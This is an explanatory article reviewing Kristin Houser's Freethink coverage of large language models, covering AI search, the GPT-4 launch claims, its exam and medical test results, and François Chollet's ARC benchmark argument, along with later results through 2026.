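# Kristin Houser's Freethink reporting on large language models and advances in AI

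## Who is Kristin Houser, and how do her articles explain AI to general readers?

Kristin Houser is a science and technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for Freethink, an online magazine about emerging technology. She started there as a staff writer and later became managing editor. She wrote her articles on chatbots, AI search, human-level AI and coding tools for readers with no technical training. They came out in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many people were encountering such systems for the first time.

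### Career and publisher

Houser came to Freethink from Futurism, another technology news site, where she was a staff writer. According to her Freethink author page, *Kristin Houser*, she also launched a music blog in Los Angeles and wrote several web series. She wrote about language models as a generalist, for readers who might have come to the site for other subjects. An older Freethink page, also titled *Kristin Houser* and dating from her time as staff writer there, includes stories about a Parkinson's drug, a Korean fusion record, a gene therapy for vision loss and a hypersonic aircraft.

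Houser is most likely now managing editor of Big Think, Freethink's sister publication, though the undated author pages conflict. Freethink's page still lists her as managing editor of Freethink, while Big Think's *Kristin Houser* has nearly the same biography but names Big Think instead. The staff list in Big Think's *Our Mission* is fairly strong evidence that she has moved. It lists Houser as managing editor and Stephen Johnson as executive editor, whereas an earlier version of the page listed Johnson as managing editor. The parent company, Big Think Media, presented Freethink and Big Think as its two publications in 2025, but its 2026 site presents only Big Think.

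That company used to be called Freethink Media. Its co-founder Chandler Tuttle is chairman and chief executive. Big Think Media's *Who We Are* also lists a director who runs media investments at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded. The company names its directors there but not its shareholders.

Freethink's stated audience was people "passionate about progress and innovation", among them engineers, startup founders and business leaders. Its parent company complained that the press was full of partisanship, negativity and fear, and offered curiosity and a constructive attitude instead. Big Think is blunter in its mission statement: "This is not a home for doomers, cynics, or know-it-alls." A publisher with that outlook has reason to prefer good news about technology, so Houser's sceptical passages on AI deserve more attention than they would in a magazine known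 for doubting the industry.

### The two formats

Her short news stories are divided into sections with labels such as "The background", "The latest" and "Looking ahead". Basic explanations, such as what a chatbot is, have their own section, so readers who don't need them can go straight to the news. The labels also separate forecasts from events, which is useful because AI companies often announce a product and a prediction on the same day.

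Her longer articles belong to Future Explored, a weekly column and newsletter that went out on Saturday mornings. They open with an imagined future scene in the present tense. Freethink's *Has AI made “learn to code” obsolete?* begins "It's 2027", and "you" have just spent a week building, alone, a website that once took a team months. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* begins "It's 2030", and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Houser defines as software with human-level intelligence, "is finally here". After the scene, Houser poses the article's question, then covers the history under "Where we've been" and the prospects under "Where we're going (maybe)".

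The bracketed "maybe" is important because the opening scene presents as fact what the article goes on to question. A reader who stopped after one paragraph would take away a prediction that Houser never makes. In the AGI article, she follows the scene almost at once with experts' forecasts, which range "from 2029 to 2300 to never". The scenes are better read as a way of explaining why the subject matters. Unlike vaguer writing about the future, they also give dates, most of them close, so anyone can go back and check.

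### Four terms she had to explain

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text in answer to a prompt. In her AGI article, Houser defines LLMs as "AIs trained on huge datasets of text to predict human-like responses". This definition is short and serviceable, but it merges two stages of training. In the main stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in any kind of text, such as a novel, a manual or a page of code. Developers then train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, which does much to make it respond like a helpful person instead of merely continuing the text.

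The prediction itself works one step at a time. Given the words "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in", a model assigns a probability to every token it knows. "1998" should get a high one, "1996" a lower one, "banana" next to nothing. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

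$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by its perplexity, the inverse of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) it gave to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Kahn (2025) noted in a Fortune profile, *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google killer*, that the search company Perplexity took its name from this measure.

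Next-word prediction also explains hallucination, the term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a true continuation from one that is merely plausible. If the software picks "1996" in the example above, the sentence is just as fluent and confident. In the AGI article, Houser does not use the term and writes of chatbots that "what they say is often false". General readers lose little by this, but "often" is imprecise, because the error rate depends heavily on the model, the question and whether the system can look things up.

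In the AGI article, Houser refers to "LLMs and similar generative AIs" without defining generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images, sound or code. Her example of a different kind of system is an AI that identifies heart problems from echocardiograms. That AI sorts existing images instead of generating new content.

She uses the heart program to explain benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. For such a program, she writes, the benchmark "might be its accuracy compared to doctors". The example works well because anyone can see what success would be, but it makes benchmarking look easier than it is. An accuracy figure depends on which scans are in the test and which doctors took it, and it means little if the program was trained on the same scans, a problem Houser discusses later in that article.

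### The AI search article

"Perplexity, Google, and the battle for AI search supremacy", from 2024, is a full example of Houser's long format and describes what search might look like in 2026. The question in its subheading, which survives in her archive at Big Think, is whether AI-powered "answer engines" can replace "the 10 blue links model", the familiar page of search results. Answer engines write an answer to a question instead of only listing links.

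Her timeline starts in 1991, when the World Wide Web became available to the public. Starting there lets readers see the list of links as one of several possible solutions to the problem of finding things online. Google's founders seem to have thought of it that way too. Larry Page said in 2001 that the ultimate version of Google would be AI that gave answers, Kahn reports, but the AI of the day was not good enough, so he and Brin built the company around links.

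Houser then explains that the new answer engines add a step to next-word prediction. The software first searches the web, then gives a language model the user's question and the pages it found, and the model writes a summary with footnotes to those pages. The model still predicts words, but having relevant pages in its input makes the words on them much more likely to appear in the answer. At its launch, ChatGPT had no web access and could use only what it had learned in training.

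The article sets out four hurdles for AI search: false answers, low-quality AI text, copying from publishers, and cost.

False answers result from the method itself. Looking things up helps, but a model can still misread a page, merge two pages or fill a gap with something plausible. A year later, Kahn judged that Perplexity's approach had reduced hallucinations and made them easier to spot, but had not eliminated them.

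Answer engines summarise what is on the web, and generative AI makes it very easy to fill the web with low-quality pages that nobody has checked. The web already contained plenty of poor material. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Kahn that when he asked Google about health insurance for his first employee in 2022, he got advertisements and marketing copy. He then tried a prototype he and his co-founders had already built. It did better, and that experience gave the company its mission. But the prototype relied on the same web, so its advantage lasts only as long as it can distinguish good pages from bad ones.

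Copying is a problem because publishers pay for the reporting that the engines summarise. A list of links sends readers to the publisher, who can show them advertisements or sell them a subscription, but a good summary removes the reason to visit.

A language model has to do new computation for every answer, so an answer generally costs more to produce than a list of links. Google also had to consider its advertising revenue, since users who get their answer immediately have fewer occasions to click on an ad. According to Kahn, its parent company, Alphabet, was making $198 billion a year from search, 57% of its revenue.

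For the search article, Houser interviewed only Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, and quoted everyone else from other outlets. Her wording usually lets an attentive reader tell which quotes come from her own interviews. In the AGI article, for example, the AI researcher François Chollet "told Freethink" some things and "told the Dwarkesh Podcast" others. The distinction matters more in the search article because her only interviewee had a product to sell.

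Shevelenko claimed that citations build trust, but the hurdles Houser describes in the same article give reason to doubt this. A footnote justifies trust only if the cited page contains the statement, and a model that produces false answers can attach a real source to a sentence that the source does not support. The page must also be right, and a model can accurately cite a page of low-quality AI text. Finally, somebody has to follow the link. Yet Srinivas told Kahn that Perplexity had been "very transparent" with publishers that the new interface "will not send you as much traffic anymore". If few readers click through to check, the footnotes reassure them mainly by being there.

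Dow Jones and the New York Post, both part of News Corp, have since sued Perplexity for copyright violations and for attributing inaccurate AI-generated answers to News Corp's publications. A citation like that does harm because the newspaper's reputation makes the error more believable. Perplexity called the allegations "misleading at best". Shevelenko still treated trust as an open problem in 2025. He told Kahn that people would get answers instead of links, and asked, "How do you trust that answer?"

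### What happened to AI search

Houser was writing only two years before 2026, the date she imagined. By the end of 2025, much of the change her subheading asked about had happened, though Google itself made a good deal of it. The company expanded AI Overviews, short written answers with citations that appear above the links. In May 2025 it announced AI Mode, which Kahn describes as working much like Perplexity, for users in the United States. "Replace" was still too strong a word, because the links remained underneath and Google had not rebuilt its main search page around AI.

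Google's share of search traffic fell below 90% at the end of 2024, for the first time in 15 years, according to figures from the analytics firm Statcounter that Kahn cites. The drop was more symbolic than large, and in November 2025 the Swiss business school IMD's *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* still put the share at 90%. Such figures may understate the shift, since they may not count questions that people ask ChatGPT instead of a search engine. Kahn thought ChatGPT was the main cause of Google's decline in share.

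Perplexity remained small. It processed 780 million queries in May 2025, while Google received 83.3 billion visits. Queries and visits are different measures, so the ratio of about one to a hundred is rough, but Google was clearly far larger. Perplexity's citations had not won over the public, either. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Kahn that consumers still trusted Google's information more than Perplexity's or ChatGPT's. Investors were easier to convince, and reports in July 2025 valued the company at $18 billion although it was still losing money.

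The "battle" in Houser's headline then extended to web browsers. In July 2025 Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with an assistant that can read open tabs, fill in forms and send emails, and in August it bid for Google's browser, Chrome, as Fortune (2025) reported. At the time, a federal judge was considering whether to make Google sell Chrome, having ruled in 2024 that the company held an illegal monopoly in search. Google escaped major penalties. Cost came up again when Perplexity's Shevelenko told Kahn that an AI browser might be too expensive for Google to give to Chrome's 3 billion users. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Google had by then already put AI answers into a search engine of comparable reach.

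Copying from publishers became the most open conflict of the four hurdles. Forbes threatened legal action against Perplexity, the BBC sent a cease-and-desist letter, and some publishers accused the company of ignoring robots.txt, a voluntary file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should not access. Perplexity signed agreements to share some advertising revenue with other publishers, including Time, Le Monde and Fortune itself (Kahn discloses this).

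The best numbers on the dispute come from Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of internet traffic. In 2015 Google copied publishers' sites twice for every visitor it sent them. By mid-2025 it copied them 18 times per visitor, OpenAI 1,500 times, and Anthropic, another AI company, 60,000 times. The ratios show how far the old exchange, in which search engines copied sites and sent visitors in return, had shifted against publishers. They don't measure lost readers, because they also rise when a company copies more pages. Cloudflare responded by blocking AI crawlers by default, while letting publishers admit the ones they choose or charge them for each visit.

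## How did she report what GPT-4 and other generative models could do?

In March 2023, Houser wrote several short news stories about generative AI products. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the language model that ChatGPT then used, on 14 March, and Microsoft, Google and others announced products around the same time. Six of the ten latest stories on her Freethink author page at that point were about generative AI. They covered GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot, a writing assistant for Gmail and Google Docs, ChatGPT in General Motors vehicles, software that makes variations on a user's pictures, and a tool that clones a user's voice and makes it speak several languages.

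The headlines are worded with uneven care. "New AI can 'reimagine' your pictures in infinite ways" has quotation marks around the verb, which implies a mind, but not around "infinite".

### Copilot

In product news, the seller usually supplies both the demonstration and the first figures, and outsiders have had no time to check either. Houser looked closely at Microsoft's demos in Freethink's *Microsoft unveils AI Copilot for its 365 apps*. She explained that Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint (separate from GitHub Copilot, which writes code), could draft a proposal from notes, pick out trends in a sales spreadsheet and turn the proposal into slides. She noticed that two warnings kept appearing in the demos, "Remember to check for accuracy" and "AI-generated content may be incorrect", and used them to introduce hallucination.

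Jared Spataro, a Microsoft vice president, said at the launch that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong", meaning that an imperfect draft still gives the user a head start. Houser herself wrote that it would probably be "unhelpfully wrong" at times too, and compared it to "a green but eager intern" who needs supervision. This is a good comparison for office workers, who need to check Copilot's work as they would an intern's. It is too generous in one respect, because an intern learns from corrections, whereas GPT-4, on which Copilot partly ran, "does not learn from its experience", as OpenAI put it in its launch post.

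She discussed only one risk, that the models could produce wrong output. She reported that Copilot's chatbot could read a user's emails, calendar and chats, but she did not mention confidentiality.

A few months earlier, ChatGPT had described its own limits incorrectly in Freethink's *An interview with ChatGPT about itself*, answering that it was "not capable of making factual errors" because it had no factual knowledge.

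### The GPT-4 launch

In the Copilot story, Houser wrote, without naming a source, that GPT-4 was less likely to hallucinate than the model then behind ChatGPT. The evidence came from OpenAI, and she had covered it in "OpenAI just launched GPT-4 — and you may already be using it". That article reported the company's findings of higher exam scores, 40% more factual output and 82% fewer responses to requests for disallowed content.

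The 40% comes from internal tests with questions designed to trip the model up. It is a relative improvement, so a model that went from 50 right answers in 100 to 70 would have improved by 40% and would still get 30 wrong. The figure doesn't show how often GPT-4 makes things up, especially in ordinary use, where the questions are different. The 82% is also relative. For every 100 forbidden requests that the old model answered, GPT-4 answered about 18, but without the starting rate nobody can tell how common such answers were. OpenAI's product page gave both numbers in one sentence that ended "on our internal evaluations", a qualifier that is easy to lose in a news story.

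The exam scores and the better behaviour came from different stages of training. OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to the first stage, next-word prediction. On TruthfulQA, an outside test built around common falsehoods, GPT-4 did only slightly better than its predecessor after that stage, but much better after further training on people's ratings. Before the further training, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched the chance that the answer was right, but afterwards the match was worse. Knowing this is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot than either percentage.

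Houser named three flaws: hallucination, filters that users could evade, and bias. She also said it was unclear how OpenAI had measured "less biased". She was right to point this out, since the company wrote only that it had "made progress" on biases in its launch post and gave no figure.

The outside praise she included was weaker evidence because it came from a company with early access to GPT-4. Such a company knows the model better than most outsiders do, but usually has a commercial reason to praise it. Freethink later corrected the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the article.

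Other reporters covered further limits that week. On launch day, Guzman (2023) built her Fortune story, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, around Altman's admission that the model was "still flawed, still limited". She also reported criticism of OpenAI for withholding technical details, such as the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), and noted that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had just laid off one of its responsible-AI teams.

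Scientific American's *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do* draws on interviews with academics with no product to sell. Jonathan May of the University of Southern California asked GPT-4 for a Petrarchan sonnet and got a Shakespearean one. When he asked about GPT-4, it replied that GPT-4 did not exist and that it was GPT-3. Annette Vee of the University of Pittsburgh was impressed by its imitation of Jorge Luis Borges, but warned that its fluent language leads people to think it reasons as they do. May's tests were simple enough for any paying ChatGPT user to repeat, so Houser could have found a similar independent view without special access.

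Scientific American also mentioned that GPT-4 had done badly on English exams. The full results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are very uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. On Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for American high-school students, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than its predecessor. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

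### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most widely repeated result was its score on a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates take to practise law. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, in about the top 10% of test-takers, while the previous model had been in the bottom 10%. Martínez (2024) disputed the ranking a year later in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its own. Martínez found that the 90th percentile roughly matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than the July group. He then compared GPT-4's reported score with other groups:

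| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for people who passed, but in his tables that percentile belongs to a score of 300. The July row is the most reliable of the three new ones because it comes from a published Illinois chart. For the last two rows, Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate their spread.

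He also tested the score itself. His trials closely reproduced the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 getting 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original trials. The essay score is less certain, because the lawyers who marked the essays did not report using an official marking guide or having trained as bar examiners. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile.

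Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 rose from the 1st percentile of July test-takers to the 68th. This supports Houser's report of a large improvement in exam scores, but not OpenAI's claim about where the model ranked among aspiring lawyers. Houser could not have had Martínez's analysis in March 2023, but she could have noticed that OpenAI's report gave no source for the percentile.

### GPT-4 against eye doctors

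Houser reported on GPT-4's test scores again in 2024, this time with figures from university researchers. In *OpenAI’s GPT-4 outperforms doctors in another new study*, she wrote that a University of Cambridge team had given the model 87 scenarios about patients with eye problems, each with four possible answers. GPT-4 scored 69%. The median score was 43% for junior doctors with no specialist training, 59% for trainee eye doctors and 76% for experts. Houser ended her opening sentence with the qualification "at least on this test".

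The headline has no such qualification, and "doctors" refers to very few people. Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested five experts, three trainees and two junior doctors. Houser gave none of these numbers. The text below the headline says GPT-4 might "know" more about eye problems than the reader's GP, but no GP took the test. The comparison is based on the two junior doctors, whose knowledge of eyes Houser described as about equal to a GP's.

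One of her figures repeats a mistake in the paper's abstract. The table of results shows that the three trainees answered 63, 59 and 57 of the 87 questions correctly, but the abstract gives those counts as percentages. The trainees' median was 59 correct answers, or 68%. GPT-4 answered 60 correctly, so it beat the median trainee by one question, not ten percentage points, and scored below the best of the three.

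The experts' scores ranged from 64% to 90%. GPT-4 beat one of them, tied with another and lost to three. Houser quoted the lead author, Arun Thirunavukarasu, who had told the Financial Times that the models' knowledge and reasoning about eye health were "now almost indistinguishable from experts". He and his colleagues were more careful in the paper, writing that GPT-4 did not match the best eye doctors. An outside specialist might have pointed this out, but Houser quoted only Thirunavukarasu.

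Her description of the test also made it sound closer to medical practice than it was. The questions came from a textbook for a British specialist exam, and the researchers classed 59 of the 87 as factual recall. A few were about statistics, ethics or research. On the 28 that required reasoning, GPT-4 got 17 right and the median expert got 23. That is too few questions to establish a real difference, but the scores don't support "almost indistinguishable" either.

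Houser left out some details that would have strengthened the case for GPT-4. The textbook was not freely available online, so the model was less likely to have seen the questions in training. The researchers also compared GPT-4 with real exam candidates, a far larger group than ten doctors. Its score of 69% was above the candidates' average of 66% and the average pass mark of about 64%. On all 347 usable questions in the textbook, however, it scored 62%, just below that pass mark.

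Houser did report that the team expected language models to assist doctors, not replace them. She left out the main caveat, that nobody had shown a good exam score to be a valid measure of clinical ability, and the researchers' view that errors and invented facts ruled out unsupervised use. The researchers had also excluded every question with an image. That removed only three questions from the mock exam, but eye doctors rely heavily on images, and GPT-4's performance tends to fall when it has to interpret them, according to *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* (2025).

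### From exam scores to patients

Near the end of the eye-care article, Houser reported that the Cambridge team thought a GP who couldn't reach a specialist might ask such a system for advice. Whether that helps depends on what the doctor does with the advice, and an exam taken by the model alone can't measure that.

Researchers at Stanford gave 50 doctors written cases based on real patients and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) recounts that the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

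Handler (2024) gave a partial explanation in *AI in Medicine*, her account for Stanford. Many of the doctors were new to chatbots and used GPT-4 like a search engine, which training might fix. A harder problem is that the written cases were tidy and complete, while a doctor admitting a patient has to collect the facts from the patient, relatives and ambulance crew before anyone can reason about them.

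*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a much larger trial, with 9,691 real patients who visited 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the health workers who saw the patients, to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Failures were rare, which made an improvement hard to detect. The researchers found no sign that the AI had harmed patients and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

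## How did she report the argument that language models are a dead end?

Houser's stories about exam scores had left open whether such scores show that AI is approaching human-level intelligence. She took up that question in "LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet," published on 3 August 2024. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In June he had helped launch ARC Prize, a contest offering more than $1 million for software that could solve puzzles of a kind he had designed.

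Houser's definition of AGI, "software with human-level intelligence", leaves open which abilities count. For Chollet, the ability that matters is learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation behind his contest, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By that standard, a program that matched people at every existing job would still fall short if it needed far more practice than they did to learn a new one.

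### Why exam scores were not enough

Houser starts with the Turing test, which an AI passes if a human judge takes it for a person. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman "passed" by posing as a teenager, dodging questions and cracking jokes. Chatbots built on LLMs later fooled people easily, but Houser thought they didn't seem very intelligent either.

Developers then turned to exams written for people, and to MMLU, a multi-subject test that researchers made for language models in 2020. Houser reprinted OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's exam results. She had reported those results as progress the year before, but this time she warned that such scores "aren't necessarily showing progress toward AGI".

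Her reason was data contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the data on which a model was trained. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 questions in an exam and can work out half of the other 60. It scores 70%, although it can solve only 50% of unfamiliar questions. In general,

$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)s$$

where $c$ is the share of questions the model has memorised and $s$ is its success rate on the rest. An outsider sees only the score. Developers seldom publish their training data, as Houser pointed out, so nobody outside the company knows $c$, and the score alone cannot reveal $s$.

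Researchers can get closer to $s$ by rewording the questions or by writing new ones after the model's training data ends. Houser reported that scores "can fall dramatically" in both cases. New questions might just be harder, but that explains the drop less well when old questions are only slightly reworded. This is the best-supported step in her argument, though she named none of the studies in her text and gave no figures for the size of the drop.

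### What an ARC task looks like

Chollet's alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he published in 2019. Each task has a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver must find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Houser compared ARC to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from 1938. She wrote that "one or two examples" establish the pattern, although the task in her illustration has three.

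Here is a small invented task with two examples. The digits stand for colours, as they do in ARC's data files, and 0 is an empty cell:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&3\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&3\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}0&4&0\\0&0&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&4&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The new input, with its solution, is:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&6\\8&0&0\\0&0&7\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&6\\8&0&7\end{bmatrix}$$

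Most people see that the coloured squares fall. Neither example has two squares in one column, but a person assumes that the 6 will land on the 7, because solid objects don't pass through each other. ARC tasks rely on this kind of basic knowledge about objects, shapes and counting, not on facts from books. Guessing is impractical, since even a three-by-three grid with ten colours has a billion possible answers, and real ARC grids can be up to 30 by 30.

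Every task has its own rule, so remembering that squares fell in one doesn't solve the next. The contest also used 100 private tasks and ran the entries offline to prevent leaks. Chollet told Houser that ARC was "designed to be resistant to memorization" and had so far "stood the test of time".

She gave these figures:

| Solver or target | ARC tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best AIs in the early contests | 20% |
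| Best AI in June 2024 | 34% |
| Best AI in early August 2024 | 43% |
| Most humans | 84% |
| Needed for the $500,000 grand prize | 85% |

Two days after publication, Freethink updated the article to add the 43% figure and clarify that the 34% dated from June. The human figure is uncertain. Chollet had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that average people recruited online scored about 85%, but the host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that they were average. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to the contest's later report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By any of these figures, people scored far higher than the software in the summer of 2024.

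### Memorised tests and the limits of LLMs

Houser's article combines the claim that models can pass benchmarks by memorising with the claim that LLMs do not lead to AGI. Evidence for the first does little to establish the second. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score is poor evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper in advance may or may not be clever.

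Houser had the research on reworded and new questions to support the memorisation claim. Chollet went further, telling her that "almost all" current benchmarks "can be solved purely via memorization", but he was her only source for this.

For the claim about AGI, she relied on the opinions of three people. She interviewed Chollet, took a quote by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, from The Next Web, and reported without a quote that Sam Altman of OpenAI did not think scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI. Altman's opinion is the most striking because his company made its money from LLMs. But her paraphrase doesn't make clear whether he thought LLMs were the wrong approach or only that they needed something more. A month later OpenAI released o1, a language model with extra training in reasoning, which suggests he thought they needed something more.

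The phrase "dead end" in the headline comes from LeCun. Chollet never uses it in the article, though he had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the podcast. His position was also less absolute than the headline. He thought the best route to AGI was to search through possible programs, using deep learning (the technology behind LLMs) to guide the search, and Houser did mention that Chollet considered deep learning worth exploring.

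Houser left out Chollet's explanation of why LLMs fail. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he described an LLM as a store of millions of small learned programs. A prompt makes the model fetch a matching program and apply it. This works well for problems that resemble the training data, but a new kind of problem requires combining old programs into a new one, which he thought LLMs could not do. His best evidence was that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored only 5% in 2024. Houser's article gives AI scores on ARC only from the contests, so it doesn't show how badly the leading chatbots did on the puzzles.

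Houser also quoted Chollet's claim on the podcast that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years." He argued that OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that LLMs had drawn effort away from everything else. Houser supported the second point by noting that generative AI received nearly half of AI funding in 2023, though nobody knows what other research would have achieved with that money. The quote was still in use in October 2026, when TechRadar made it its quote of the day and Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presented it as a criticism of the industry's "overindulgence" in LLMs.

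An early response, Mind Matters' *Programmer*, quoted Houser's article twice, then suggested that AGI might be impossible in principle because people think things that no computer can compute. The site's publisher promotes "human exceptionalism". Nothing in Houser's article implies that AGI is impossible, and Chollet had offered prize money to bring it closer. Mind Matters also wrote that the contest used Raven's matrices as its test, but Houser had said only that ARC was similar to them.

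### The missing case for scaling

Houser quoted nobody who thought larger LLMs might lead to AGI. At least some of the opposing arguments were available to her, because Patel pressed Chollet with objections in the interview she took the "set back" quote from.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contains a strong version of that case. The company trained small models, measured how their prediction error fell as they used more computing power, and fitted a curve:

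$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computing power used in training, $b$ is a negative number and $c$ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. The curve correctly predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Some practical skills, such as writing short programs, were predictable too. If more computing power reliably produces better models, a company can justify spending heavily on the next one without knowing how intelligence works.

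Chollet would reply that the curve measures success on text like the training data, while ARC tests problems unlike it. The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o supported his view. In August 2024 he had a good argument against scaling alone, but a much weaker one against everything developers might build on top of an LLM.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI tested the distinction within five months. In December 2024, Chollet reported that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC tasks, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. The higher score exceeded the 85% Houser had given as the threshold for the grand prize, but OpenAI was not eligible because entrants had to publish their code. The best entries in the 2024 contest reached only about 55%.

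o3 cost about $26 per task at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the other, while a person would do a task for about $5. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of ARC's public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody could say how much it had helped.

Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" but did not accept that it refuted him. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. He admitted he was speculating, but he believed that o3 wrote out many possible chains of reasoning, judged them and kept the best. In his terms, this was an LLM-guided search for a new program, close to what he had recommended.

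His defence is fair as a claim about scaling alone. In March 2026, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper still reported poor results on the original ARC for LLMs that answer without this kind of reasoning. But o3 was a language model with further training, built by the company he had accused of delaying AGI. Anyone who took Houser's headline to mean that researchers should look beyond language models would not have expected the breakthrough to come from one.

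Chollet also denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles. The actual score in May 2025 was far lower, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. OpenAI had released a different version of o3 by then, so the two results probably come from different systems. The new tasks kept the grids but combined several rules, and took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

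AI systems soon scored highly on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, along with 98.5% on the original ARC. In December the contest finally awarded its grand prize to Yi-Chia Chen, who scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The previous year's winner had scored 24%. Three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

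Some of the progress on these grids may come from contamination, the problem ARC was supposed to avoid. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or its colour code. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so that few hidden tasks are unfamiliar. Chollet's remark to Houser about the test of time had held true for about five years.

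### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6

In March 2026, the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which it designed to be harder to prepare for. It replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful human needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human takes 10 gets 1%.

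The best model scored 0.5% at launch. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average player would do worse.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup in November and 70.3% on the standard one, a figure the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted from ARC Prize.

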